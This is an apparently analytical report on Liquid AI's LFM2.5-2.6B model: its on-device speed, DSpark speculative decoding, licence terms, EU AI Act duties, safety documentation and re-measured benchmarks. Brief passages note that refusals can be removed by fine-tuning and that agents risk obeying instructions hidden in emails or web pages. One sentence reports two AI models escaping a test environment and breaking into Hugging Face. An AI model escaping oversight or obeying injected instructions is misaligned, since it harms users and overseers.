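1,000 / 30 ≈ 33 seconds
```

A reply of that length is realistic. When KikoCis limited replies to 900 tokens, the more compressed copies sometimes used all 900 on reasoning and gave no answer. With a limit of 2,600, they answered the same prompts correctly.

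A task with three tool calls and a final answer needs four such replies, which take more than two minutes in total. The phone also has to read the prompt, and 1,500 tokens of tools and instructions would add about 10 seconds at the 143 tokens per second that LFM2-2.6B reached on a Galaxy S25. With a KV cache, the phone reads those tokens only once, but each long tool result adds a new delay. Even on visible-cx's M2 Pro, a prompt of 14,566 tokens took 27 seconds to read. Decoding slowed much less, to 32 tokens per second.

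An iPhone 17 Pro is somewhat faster than the phone in Liquid AI's announcement because Pipette uses the iPhone's GPU. The iPhone took 8.0 seconds to read 1,024 tokens and write 256, so it wrote at least 32 tokens per second. Writing 1,000 tokens would therefore take 31 seconds or less, compared with about 50 seconds with the LiteRT community's CPU version.

The larger models that LFM2.5-2.6B competes with are much slower on this phone. Nanbeige4.2-3B took 21.4 seconds for the same test and used 4.0 GB of memory, while Qwen3.5-9B took more than 25 seconds and used 6.9 GB. This speed advantage is a stronger argument for Liquid AI's model than the release benchmarks, which it split evenly with Qwen3.5-9B, because few users would wait three times as long for answers of similar quality.

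But LFM2.5-2.6B is also slow for a user who wants an answer within a minute. Artificial Analysis calculated how its average score on five tests would change if each answer were limited to the tokens it can generate on the iPhone in that time. The score would fall from 63 to 38, because many answers would end before the model had finished reasoning. Nanbeige4.2-3B's score would fall from 63 to 18.

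Developers can make the model skip its reasoning, as visible-cx did by changing the chat template so that the reasoning passage closes as soon as it opens. The model then filled in a fixed JSON form ten times on the M2 Pro, taking 3 to 4 seconds each time, and the structure was always correct. Skipping the reasoning may suit simple data extraction, but nobody has published how much this reduces accuracy on harder tasks.

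Long runs may be slower than these figures suggest, because phones slow down when hot and Pipette lets the device cool before each timed run. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), a Galaxy S24 Ultra running another model slowed gradually over 20 consecutive runs. The phone used about 0.146 joules per token, or about 41 watt-hours per million tokens, which is roughly two full charges of a large phone battery. LFM2.5-2.6B could use more or less energy, but a phone running an agent through millions of tokens would still need to be charged along the way.

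### How DSpark works

On 20 August 2026, Liquid AI released a way to speed up decoding without compressing the model, described in *LFM2.5-DSpark*. It is a form of speculative decoding, a method from *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Checking ten tokens takes about ten times as much computation as writing one, but the processor reads the main model's parameters only once, and that reading takes most of the time.

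Researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University designed the version that Liquid AI adapted, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, describe. For LFM2.5-2.6B, each round works like this:

1. The round starts from the last token the main model chose.
2. The draft model takes this token, along with numbers from inside the main model that summarize the text so far. In a single pass, it scores the candidates for each of the next nine positions.
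3. A small extra part, the sequential head, picks the nine tokens from left to right, adjusting the scores at each position to fit the token before it.
4. The main model processes the nine tokens together and works out which token it would have chosen at each position.
5. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and puts the main model's own choice there. The next round starts from that token.

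If all nine tokens match the main model's predictions, the same pass also produces a tenth. Each round therefore produces one to ten tokens.

The sequential head is needed because the draft model scores all nine positions at once, without knowing which tokens it will pick. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a reply that could start with "of course" or "no problem". A drafter that fills each position separately may write "of problem". The head adds a correction for each pair of neighbouring tokens:

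```
final score = draft model's score + correction(previous token, candidate)
```

After "of", the correction makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. A full table of corrections for a vocabulary of 128,000 would need 16.4 billion entries, far more than the number of parameters in the main model. DSpark approximates this table by multiplying two narrow tables of 128,000 × 256 numbers, which together have 65.5 million parameters. According to Liquid AI, the draft model's five attention layers add 241.2 million and its connection to the main model adds another 21.0 million, for a total of about 328 million. The draft model reuses the main model's vocabulary table.

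### Why the output stays the same

Suppose the text so far is "The", and the draft has five tokens instead of nine:

| Position | Draft | Main model's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meeting | meeting | Kept |
| 2 | is | is | Kept |
| 3 | at | at | Kept |
| 4 | noon | three | Replaced with "three" |
| 5 | tomorrow | Depends on "noon" | Discarded |

The main model has written "meeting is at three" in one pass instead of four. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), the software keeps a drafted token only if it is the main model's first choice after the same preceding text. A bad draft therefore wastes time, but the output is the same as if the main model had written it alone. The one exception in practice is rounding, because processing several tokens together can slightly change the scores and so change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

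Liquid AI recommends a temperature of 0.1, so most users will have some randomness. In that case, standard speculative decoding keeps a drafted token with probability

```
min(1, main model's probability / draft model's probability)
```

If the draft model gives a token a probability of 60% and the main model gives it 30%, the software keeps the token half the time. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gives a lower probability than the main model does. Each token therefore has the same probability of appearing as it would with the main model alone.

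### What DSpark gains

Liquid AI tested DSpark with 16-bit parameters, temperature 0 and one request at a time. On the Mac, it limited answers to 256 tokens. The table shows tokens per second with and without DSpark.

| Test | Tokens per round (H100) | H100 | M4 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 5.42 | 326 → 1,000 | 61 → 137 |
| HumanEval | 4.54 | 326 → 835 | 61 → 161 |
| MBPP | 4.71 | 326 → 861 | 62 → 132 |
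| GSM8K | 4.32 | 312 → 693 | 60 → 143 |
| MT-Bench | 5.07 | 325 → 933 | 62 → 123 |
| Mean | 4.81 | 323 → 864 (2.67x) | 61 → 139 (2.27x) |

Both averages exceed the bandwidth ceilings for ordinary decoding, which are 620 tokens per second on the H100 and at most 101 on the M4 Max. Those ceilings assume that the processor reads the parameters once per token, but here each read yields several tokens. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) reported the same effect for the Chinchilla model.

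The 4.81 tokens per round include one that the main model adds itself, so the main model accepts about 3.8 of the nine guesses. The speedup is less than 4.81 times because each round takes longer than an ordinary step, about 1.8 times as long on the H100. On the M4 Max, a round takes about twice as long as an ordinary step and produces 4.42 tokens on average, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark*. The M4 Max gained the least speed on MT-Bench, a test of open conversation, because it averaged only 3.33 tokens per round there.

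The time to produce a function call is more relevant for an agent. DSpark reduced it by an average of 57% on the M4 Max in tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. At DSpark's average speed on that chip, a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 7 seconds instead of 16.

mlboydaisuke reached the same 139 tokens per second on an M4 Max simply by using a 4-bit copy. That saves memory but costs some accuracy, whereas DSpark keeps the accuracy and needs more memory. Developers can combine the two methods, but Liquid AI has not published speeds for the combination. The gain would probably be smaller than 2.27 times, because a 4-bit model already spends less time reading its parameters.

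Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark-GGUF* offers the draft model in files of 664, 349 and 191 MB, and the smallest reduces the number of tokens accepted per round by only about 3%. The draft model also needs memory to store the conversation. Based on its published dimensions, its five attention layers would add 10 KiB per token at 16 bits, or about 1.3 GB for a full context window. Liquid AI calls the extra memory minimal, which is true for short conversations but not for the longest ones.

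The company has not published DSpark results for a phone either. The gain could be much smaller on a phone's CPU, which has less spare computing power to check nine guesses at once.

DSpark also changes whether LFM2.5-8B-A1B or LFM2.5-2.6B is faster on the M4 Max. Without it, the 8B model generates 90 tokens per second and LFM2.5-2.6B generates 61. With it, the 8B model reaches only 106, while LFM2.5-2.6B reaches 139. The 8B model gains less because it is a mixture of experts, so checking several tokens at once means reading more experts, whereas LFM2.5-2.6B reads all its parameters anyway. Liquid AI also blames the current Mac software for the smaller gain.

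### Many requests at once

A server can share each reading of the parameters among many users, even without DSpark. In Liquid AI's release test, one H100 produced almost 15,000 tokens per second in total, about 46 times its speed for a single request. Over a day this comes to

```
15,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 billion tokens
```

Liquid AI ran the model with 16-bit parameters and kept the number of active requests constant by replacing each one as soon as it finished. Each request had 1,024 tokens of input and up to 256 of output. Agents usually need longer texts, which leave room for fewer requests in memory. A request's KV cache takes 21 MB at 1,280 tokens and 0.54 GB at 32K. An H100 with 80 GB of memory could hold the model and about 140 requests at 32K tokens, or about 35 at the full 128K. A server for long agent tasks would probably produce far fewer than 1.3 billion tokens a day.

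DSpark's advantage shrinks as a server handles more requests at once, and Liquid AI found that it disappears at about 128. A rough calculation shows that DSpark's extra tokens make computation the bottleneck at that load. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At two operations per parameter for each token, computation takes longer than reading the parameters from memory once a pass includes about 300 tokens. Ordinary decoding for 128 requests processes 128 tokens per pass, while DSpark processes ten per request, or 1,280, and the server discards about half of that work.

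Cheng and colleagues built a fix for this into DSpark. A confidence head estimates how likely the main model is to accept each drafted token, and a scheduler drops those unlikely to be accepted when the server is busy. In DeepSeek's live service, the full system generated text for DeepSeek-V4-Flash users 60% to 85% faster than the company's earlier method, which drafted one token at a time, at the same total throughput.

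Liquid AI left the scheduler off in its server tests and always checked all nine guesses. In the company's experiments, the scheduler also dropped tokens that the main model would have accepted, and the loss outweighed the computation saved. The model's size may explain the difference from DeepSeek's result. Checking one more token takes little computation in a model with 2.69 billion parameters, so dropping it saves less.

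## Licence, legal duties and published safety information

Anyone can download LFM2.5-2.6B, but a company with annual revenue of $10 million or more needs a separate commercial licence to use it in its business. Because of this condition, Liquid AI probably does not qualify for an exemption under the EU AI Act. The Act's rules for such models became enforceable two days before the release.

### Who may use the model commercially

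The LFM Open License v1.0, published in Liquid AI's *LFM License*, is the widely used open-source licence Apache 2.0 with a few changes. Anyone may copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying royalties. The main change is Section 5, which bars companies at or above the revenue threshold from commercial use, meaning any use "for direct or indirect commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The threshold does not apply to nonprofits using the model for non-commercial or research purposes.

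The threshold applies to the revenue of the whole company, including any parent, subsidiary or sister company under the same control, not just to revenue from the model. A startup with little revenue therefore pays nothing, even if it has millions of users. A ten-person laboratory needs a commercial licence if it is owned by a large group.

One user asked on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page whether the limit applies to working on a commercial project or only to selling the model. According to the company's explanation of the licence, updated on 15 October 2026, it covers more than selling the model, and using the model inside a business can count as commercial even if it brings in no revenue directly. Internal research, testing and evaluation remain free.

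The limit may also apply to the model's output. An intern who had used LFM2.5-2.6B to write reasoning examples for training another model asked on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page whether an employer above the limit could use them. According to the reply, the employer would need a commercial licence if the intern had generated the examples as part of the job, except for research or testing. The licence has no clause about outputs, so this reading depends on its broad definition of commercial use.

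### Modified versions and growing companies

Developers can fine-tune the model, keep the result private and sell it under their own terms. If they distribute it, they must include a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed.

Developers who build on the model can't use their own terms to remove the revenue limit for their customers. Suppose a startup with $2 million in revenue fine-tunes the model to sort medical letters and sells it to a for-profit hospital group with $500 million in revenue. The startup can use the free licence, but the hospital group needs a licence from Liquid AI. A startup that sells mainly to large businesses should settle how its customers will be licensed before it builds a product on the model. Liquid AI offers to discuss licences that cover a developer's customers.

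A company that grows past $10 million loses its free commercial rights, even though the licence describes its grants as "perpetual". If the company continues commercial use without a new agreement, the licence ends automatically and the company must delete every copy of the model, including its fine-tuned versions. Apache 2.0 has no such general clause.

### Is it open source?

In the August announcement, Liquid AI told developers they could "Download, fine-tune, and deploy without restrictions". That is wrong for large companies, and even small ones have to follow the redistribution rules. Liquid AI's *Build with Liquid* gives the $10 million limit clearly but also contains the phrase "Everything we open-source".

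LFM2.5-2.6B is an open-weight model, but its licence does not meet the usual definition of open source. The best-known definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, bars licences from discriminating against any group or restricting business use. The initiative's separate definition for AI also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *LFM2* (2026) covers LFM2-24B-A2B, an earlier open-weight model from Liquid AI under the same licence. According to the index, the Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence. The index lists no data sources or training code for the model.

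### Between two thresholds in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, a level that the Commission associates with about one billion parameters and a large dataset. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" and adds duties such as risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

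The estimate for LFM2.5-2.6B, about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, lies between the two:

```
5.5 × 10^23 / 10^23          = 5.5 times the lower threshold
10^25 / (5.5 × 10^23)        ≈ 18 times below the upper threshold
```

Only a large error in the estimate would change the result. The estimate leaves out post-training, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's development, so a full count would put the model further above the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but LFM2.5-2.6B is far below that level.

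Being based in Boston doesn't exempt Liquid AI from the EU rules. Under the EU's guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a free download can count as placing a model on the EU market, and a company that uploads its model to a site like Hugging Face remains responsible for it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer can avoid some of this responsibility by explicitly excluding the EU. The LFM Open License contains no such exclusion.

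### Why the open-source exemption probably fails

The Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from three of the five basic duties. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model without payment. The guidelines list terms that disqualify a licence, including limits based on the number of users and requirements to buy a commercial licence for certain uses. They also treat a model as monetised if it is free for academic users but businesses or large-scale users must pay.

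Liquid AI could argue that its licence sets a limit based on revenue, which the European Commission's guidelines don't mention, and that small businesses can use the model for free. This argument seems weak, because the Commission accepts few conditions on use beyond attribution, sharing under similar terms and narrow safety rules. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

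The table shows the five duties and what Liquid AI's model card contained on 8 September 2026.

| Duty | Would the exemption remove it? | On the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, on request | Yes | Publication not required |
| Information for developers who build on the model | Yes | Design, intended uses and settings, but no sources for the training data |
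| An authorised representative in the EU | Yes | None named |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | No | None |
| A public summary of the training content | No | None |

The last row shows the clearest gap, because it doesn't depend on how a court would classify the licence. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer must publish the summary on its own website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the time it places the model on the EU market. The Hugging Face page is one of those channels. Liquid AI may have published a summary elsewhere. Maynard points out that nobody keeps a registry of these documents, so failing to find one doesn't prove it is missing.

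Other developers are also missing some public summaries of training content. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5 using the Commission's template. A similar document for LFM2.5-2.6B would give developers much more information about its training data.

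### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. LFM2.5-2.6B came out on 4 August 2026, so it gets no such delay. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the EU has postponed other parts of the Act, which concern high-risk systems.

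According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to fix problems or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Members of the public can file complaints, as can developers who build on a model and find its documentation inadequate.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so the ceiling for a startup like Liquid AI is probably €15 million. An early inspection seems unlikely because the evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and the most powerful models are a more obvious priority.

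### What developers take on

A developer who fine-tunes LFM2.5-2.6B will almost never become responsible for it as a general-purpose model. The Commission's test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation:

```
5.5 × 10^23 / 3 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 operations
```

Reaching the threshold would take about 11 trillion tokens, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens uses less than a ten-thousandth of that compute.

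The developer still has duties for the finished product. Since August 2026, chatbots sold in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Stricter rules could apply to products that build on the model card's recruitment example. An agent that only looks up an interview date is a simple assistant, but the EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027.

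### What is public about safety

Five weeks after the release, Liquid AI's model card had no safety evaluation. Its warnings against certain uses are about what the model can do well. The only safety measure in the August announcement is the "hard safety gate" in the final stage of training. The European index found a similar gap in the card for LFM2-24B-A2B, which had no information about risks in later use.

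One of the release benchmarks, Claw-Eval, penalises forbidden actions, but Liquid AI published only the average score, 62.85. That score could come from an agent that sometimes breaks rules or from one that obeys them but often leaves work unfinished.

There appears to be no published outside safety test of LFM2.5-2.6B either. Such a test would need to check at least whether the model helps users with harmful requests and whether, as an agent, it harms its own user, for example by deleting files or obeying instructions hidden in an email or web page. The second risk matters more for a model designed to work with personal data and tools. Even scores for ordinary harmful requests need careful interpretation, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* examines how well automated safety tests work on small models.

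A copy of LFM2.5-2.6B on a laptop has no server filter, so its safety depends on its own training and any safeguards the developer adds. Server filters affected the results of *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that follows changes in legislation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because filters on their developers' servers blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. Models judged on their own behaviour scored from 0.17 (Mistral Large) to 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5).

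Results on the same benchmark are a reason not to assume that Liquid AI's other training made the model safer. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 of V3.2, a related model tested without reasoning. Qwen3-235B scored 0.07 lower on non-English prompts, despite being trained on many languages. LFM2.5-2.6B also always reasons, and because it supports 16 languages, a useful safety test would cover more than English.

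### After the download

Liquid AI cannot look for misuse, block an account, or replace the model for everyone at once when copies are on other people's devices, as a company can when it runs a model on its own servers. If Liquid AI finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and warn people, but each user has to install the update.

Removing the original page would not remove the many copies that already exist. Hugging Face counted 116,730 downloads of LFM2.5-2.6B in the month before 8 September, though one person or automated system can account for many of them. Other developers host converted versions, and Ollama, a separate service, offers a copy of the related 8B model as *lfm2.5:8b*.

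The licence gives Liquid AI little power to stop misuse. If a business breaks the revenue rule, the company can demand that it delete its copies, but the licence does not list any forbidden uses. A small fraud operation would break the law but might not break the licence. Liquid AI could add narrow safety terms, which the Commission accepts even in open-source licences, but it would still have no technical way to enforce them.

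Developers can also retrain the model to comply with requests that it refuses. Liquid AI provides fine-tuning guides for legitimate purposes, and the same methods work for removing refusals. The company also released the base checkpoint, which has had no post-training.

The lack of central control benefits users in ways beyond the privacy and low cost that Liquid AI promotes. A business can test one version thoroughly and keep using it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it.

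Open access also helps outsiders find faults. The AI Act's stated reason for its open-source exemption is that open models "can contribute to research and innovation in the market". LFM2.5-2.6B probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, but researchers can still download it, run it without Liquid AI's supervision and publish what they find. Keeping a model on a company's servers does not guarantee control either. In July 2026, as 高 recounts, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

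### How large is the risk?

The model's limited ability makes the most serious kinds of misuse unlikely. It answered few of the hard research and factual questions in the release benchmarks correctly, so someone seeking expert help with a weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack would get unreliable advice. Much stronger models are also available.

Cheap, simple misuse, such as writing scam messages in large numbers, is more plausible because the model follows instructions well and costs nothing per token to run. But Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models of similar ability can also be downloaded, so withholding LFM2.5-2.6B would do little to limit a scammer's options.

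Ordinary accidents are probably the more common danger. An agent can overwrite a document or send a message to the wrong person, and one early user reported an overwritten document. Developers can limit the damage through the harness by giving the agent access only to the folders it needs, keeping backups, and requiring the user to approve every deletion, payment and outgoing message. These limits also work when the model misunderstands an instruction.

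## Scores measured again, and the model's successor, August to October 2026

Between August and October 2026, outside developers reran some of the tests in Liquid AI's August table, and the company retested LFM2.5-2.6B to compare it with a successor, LFM3-1.7B. The new scores support the claim that LFM2.5-2.6B follows instructions well, but the model failed almost completely on very long texts and on several kinds of agent task that the August table left out.

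### An attempt to reproduce two scores

The developers who asked Liquid AI for its test settings were already rerunning the tests. Their post on Liquid AI's Hugging Face page gives results for two tests. They recorded any setting the company had not disclosed as unknown, rather than treating their own guess as official.

On BFCLv4, the function-calling test, LFM2.5-2.6B scored 49.43%, which is 7.45 points below the published 56.88%. The developers used the company's public test code and all 5,217 results were valid, so crashes can't explain the gap. If every result counted equally, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. BFCL gives some categories more weight, which makes the real error larger, but probably not large enough for chance to explain the gap.

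The developers did find one discrepancy. Liquid AI's code requests a temperature of 0.001, but the version of vLLM it uses raises any positive temperature below 0.01 to 0.01. For two candidate tokens, the effect is easy to calculate:

```
chance of the lower-scoring token = 1 / (1 + e^(gap / temperature))
```

At a temperature of 0.01, the model picks the lower-scoring token 12% of the time if the two scores differ by 0.02, but less than 0.01% of the time if they differ by 0.1. At 0.001, both chances are practically zero. So the change matters only when the scores are nearly tied, and Liquid AI's original run may have had it too. Differences in the reasoning settings or in the code that reads each model's calls are more likely causes.

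With 49.43%, LFM2.5-2.6B would fall just below Qwen3.5-4B's published 50.56%. That comparison isn't fair, though, because the same setup might also lower Qwen's score.

Liquid AI's recommended settings vary between its own pages. Liquid AI recommends a temperature of 0.1, sampling from the 50 most likely tokens and a repetition penalty of 1.1 on the model card. The sample code in its Hugging Face article uses 0.2, 80 and 1.05 for the same settings.

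Liquid AI had not replied to the developers by late August. In October, it published a new BFCLv4 score of 55.89%, a point below the old one. The company can evidently reproduce its result with its own setup, but a developer who runs the public code may get a much lower score.

### One model, three scores

The developers also ran Qwen3.5-4B three times on IFStruct, Liquid AI's test of structured data. They used the same parameters and random seeds each time, changing only whether the model reasoned and how the software separated the reasoning from the answer. The model scored 86.00%, 61.50% and 16.00%, compared with the 36.25% Liquid AI had published.

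All three scores are multiples of 0.5, so the developers probably used 200 prompts instead of the full 2,000. With 200 prompts, the standard error is at most about 3.5 points, which is small compared with a spread of 70.

The cause may be how the IFStruct checker finds and removes the model's reasoning. Some chat templates put the marker that opens the reasoning in the prompt, so the model's reply contains only the closing one. A checker that needs both would treat the reasoning as part of the answer and reject it, even if the JSON that follows is correct. Nobody has confirmed that this happened in August.

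In October, Liquid AI scored Qwen3.5-4B at 87.05% on the same test, close to the developers' best result. The August score was therefore due far more to the test setup than to the model's ability, and LFM2.5-2.6B's 49-point lead over Qwen3.5-4B was an artefact of that setup.

### Scores from outside the company

Opper, which sells access to many AI models, lists what it calls independent scores for Liquid AI's model. It doesn't name the tester, but the test names match those Artificial Analysis uses. Four of the tests also appear in Liquid AI's October table.

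| Test | What it covers | Opper | Liquid AI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 14% | 16.32% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 56% | 57.78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions in many fields | 6% | 5.88% |
| Long-context reasoning (AA-LCR) | Questions about long documents | 6% | 6.00% |

The two sets differ by less than 2.5 points in every row, which makes Liquid AI's October figures for its older model more credible, including the very low ones. Opper also lists 0% on GDPval, a test of professional work tasks.

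Overall ratings are less useful. Opper lists the model at 8.4 on a previous version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while LLMBase lists an intelligence score of 11.0. The two sites may be using different versions of the index.

In late November, Artificial Analysis's own page on Liquid AI listed two models, but not LFM2.5-2.6B. Its successor, LFM3-1.7B, scored 6 on version 5.0.2 of the index, and a vision model, LFM3-VL-2B, scored 2. These scores can't be compared directly with Opper's 8.4 for LFM2.5-2.6B, which came from an older version of the index with different tests.

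### The August tests, repeated in October

Liquid AI announced LFM3-1.7B on 27 October with a table of 29 scores for each of six models. Nine of the rows repeat tests from August. In the table below, arrows point from the August score to the October score.

| Test | LFM2.5-2.6B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | -29.50 → -33.17 | -49.03 → -15.33 | -54.30 → -57.17 | -50.43 → -28.00 |
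| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.41 → 60.57 | 63.77 → 71.00 | 60.85 → 61.99 | 69.86 → 69.86 |
| IFBench | 59.17 → 60.48 | 39.24 → 44.56 | 48.40 → 38.16 | 56.47 → 48.84 |
| Multi-IF | 80.07 → 84.80 | 77.35 → 81.03 | 55.67 → 80.32 | 62.55 → 84.44 |
| IFStruct | 85.49 → 82.18 | 76.65 → 78.45 | 36.25 → 87.05 | 78.50 → 89.20 |
| BFCLv4 | 56.88 → 55.89 | 46.39 → 48.25 | 50.56 → 55.12 | 60.13 → 62.83 |
| ToolSandbox | 77.83 → 78.04 | 65.00 → 69.27 | 75.55 → 75.40 | 76.44 → 76.41 |
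| Claw-Eval average (EN) | 62.85 → 62.63 | 58.02 → 56.14 | 62.28 → 61.96 | 66.53 → 66.53 |
| BrowseComp+ (OpenClaw) | 26.89 → 26.33 | 15.90 → 21.00 | 24.46 → 24.67 | 27.23 → 38.00 |

LFM2.5-2.6B's scores changed by less than five points in every row. The other models' scores changed much more, mostly upwards, although their parameters were the same. Liquid AI probably improved the setup for those models. It seems to have reused some old results, however, such as Qwen3.5-9B's scores on LiveCodeBench and Claw-Eval, which are identical to the earlier ones.

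These corrections weaken the August claim that LFM2.5-2.6B is competitive with Qwen3.5-9B, a model 3.6 times its size. It beat the larger model on five of these nine tests in August but on only three in October. With the new scores in the full August table, it wins four of the twelve tests instead of six. One of those four is the banking test that every model failed, and another is Multi-IF, where its lead shrank from 17.52 points to 0.36.

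IFBench remains LFM2.5-2.6B's clearest win. Its lead over Qwen3.5-9B grew to 11.64 points, partly because Qwen's score fell, but it would still lead by four points if Qwen had kept its August score. It scored 95.39% on IFEval, an older test of instruction following, ahead of every model in the table except LFM3-1.7B. On ToolSandbox, its lead over Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about a point and a half.

The October table also includes MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.5 billion parameters and was not in the August comparison. It beat LFM2.5-2.6B in 22 of the 29 rows, including IFBench (62.08) and BFCLv4 (62.65). LFM2.5-2.6B did better on Claw-Eval, BrowseComp+, ToolSandbox and the other three instruction-following tests. For a phone owner, this comparison is more useful than the one with Qwen3.5-9B, because MiniCPM5-2B and LFM2.5-2.6B are almost the same size.

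Liquid AI also replaced the τ³-Bench banking test with an average over four domains. Local Model Watch's *「LFM3-1.7B-GGUF」長文脈対応のエージェント向けテキスト生成モデル* (2026) specifies this in its copy of the LFM3-1.7B card's results. On this average, LFM2.5-2.6B scored 56.77 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 67.11. If banking is one of the four domains and the August banking scores still hold, the two models average about 74 and 88 on the other three. LFM2.5-2.6B can therefore handle many simulated customers, but noticeably fewer than Qwen3.5-9B.

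### Declining to answer

LFM2.5-2.6B lost first place on AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. The table, calculated from Liquid AI's scores, shows how each model handled the questions in October.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Incorrect in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 86.4% | |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9.1% | 14.1% | 76.7% | |
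| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.8% | 25.2% | 65.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.2% | 41.2% | 45.7% | 71.7% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.8% | 41.9% | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.7% | 72.8% | 11.5% | 71.9% |

In August, Qwen3.5-9B declined or gave a partly correct answer 7% of the time. In October, it did so 46% of the time, and its share of correct answers fell from 21% to 13%. How often it declines evidently depends on the test setup as well as its training.

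This also removes an advantage that LFM2.5-2.6B seemed to have as a search agent. If an agent searches only when the model doesn't give a full answer, and 80% of searches succeed, LFM2.5-2.6B would now get 48% of the questions right and Qwen3.5-9B 50%. On the August scores, the figures were 52% and 27%.

LFM3-1.7B's index of 0.50 is the best in the table, but a model that declined every question would score 0. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than LFM2.5-2.6B and scored higher because it answered far less often. When it gave a full answer, it was right about half the time, compared with about one time in six for LFM2.5-2.6B.

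### Passing the same task three times

In October, Liquid AI supplemented its average scores on Claw-Eval with pass^3, the share of tasks that a model passes in all three attempts.

| Model | Average score | Passed all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 68.64 | 51.40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.53 | 51.87% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 62.63 | 37.52% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.96 | 42.99% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 60.74 | 34.58% |
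| Gemma 4 E4B | 56.14 | 22.43% |

LFM2.5-2.6B is four points behind Qwen3.5-9B in average score but 14 points behind on pass^3. It also scores below Qwen3.5-4B on pass^3, despite a slightly higher average. Most of the pass^3 scores match whole numbers of successes out of 107 tasks, so the gap to Qwen3.5-4B is about six tasks, which could be chance, and the gap to Qwen3.5-9B is about 15.

LFM2.5-2.6B failed at least one attempt on more than 62% of the tasks, so a user should expect some failures even on tasks it has completed before.

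### Near-total failure on long texts

In October, Liquid AI added two long-context tests, and LFM2.5-2.6B came last on both by a wide margin.

RULER uses artificial texts of a chosen length, here 128K tokens. In its simplest tasks, the model has to find one fact, such as a random number, hidden in irrelevant text. In others, it has to find several facts, follow a chain of variables that refer to one another, or work out which words occur most often. AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, consists of questions whose answers depend on several real documents, which together average about 100,000 tokens.

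| Model | AA-LCR | RULER at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 6.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.33 | 18.82 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 49.34 | 37.96 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 52.83 | 65.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.67 | 84.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.00 | 87.11 |

A score of 1.15 is low enough to look like a misprint, but it fits the average that Liquid AI printed at the bottom of the table. LFM2.5-2.6B's 29 scores add up to 914.81:

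```
914.81 / 29 = 31.55
```

The RULER score may exaggerate the problem. If a prompt takes up nearly all of the 131,072-token window, the model has little room left to reason and answer. LFM3-1.7B has a window twice as large, so it doesn't face this limit at 128K.

Too little room for the reply is a much weaker explanation for the AA-LCR score, because a typical prompt in that test leaves about 31,000 tokens. LFM2.5-2.6B still answered only 6% of the questions correctly. Opper's figure matches Liquid AI's, so an error in Liquid AI's own run is less likely.

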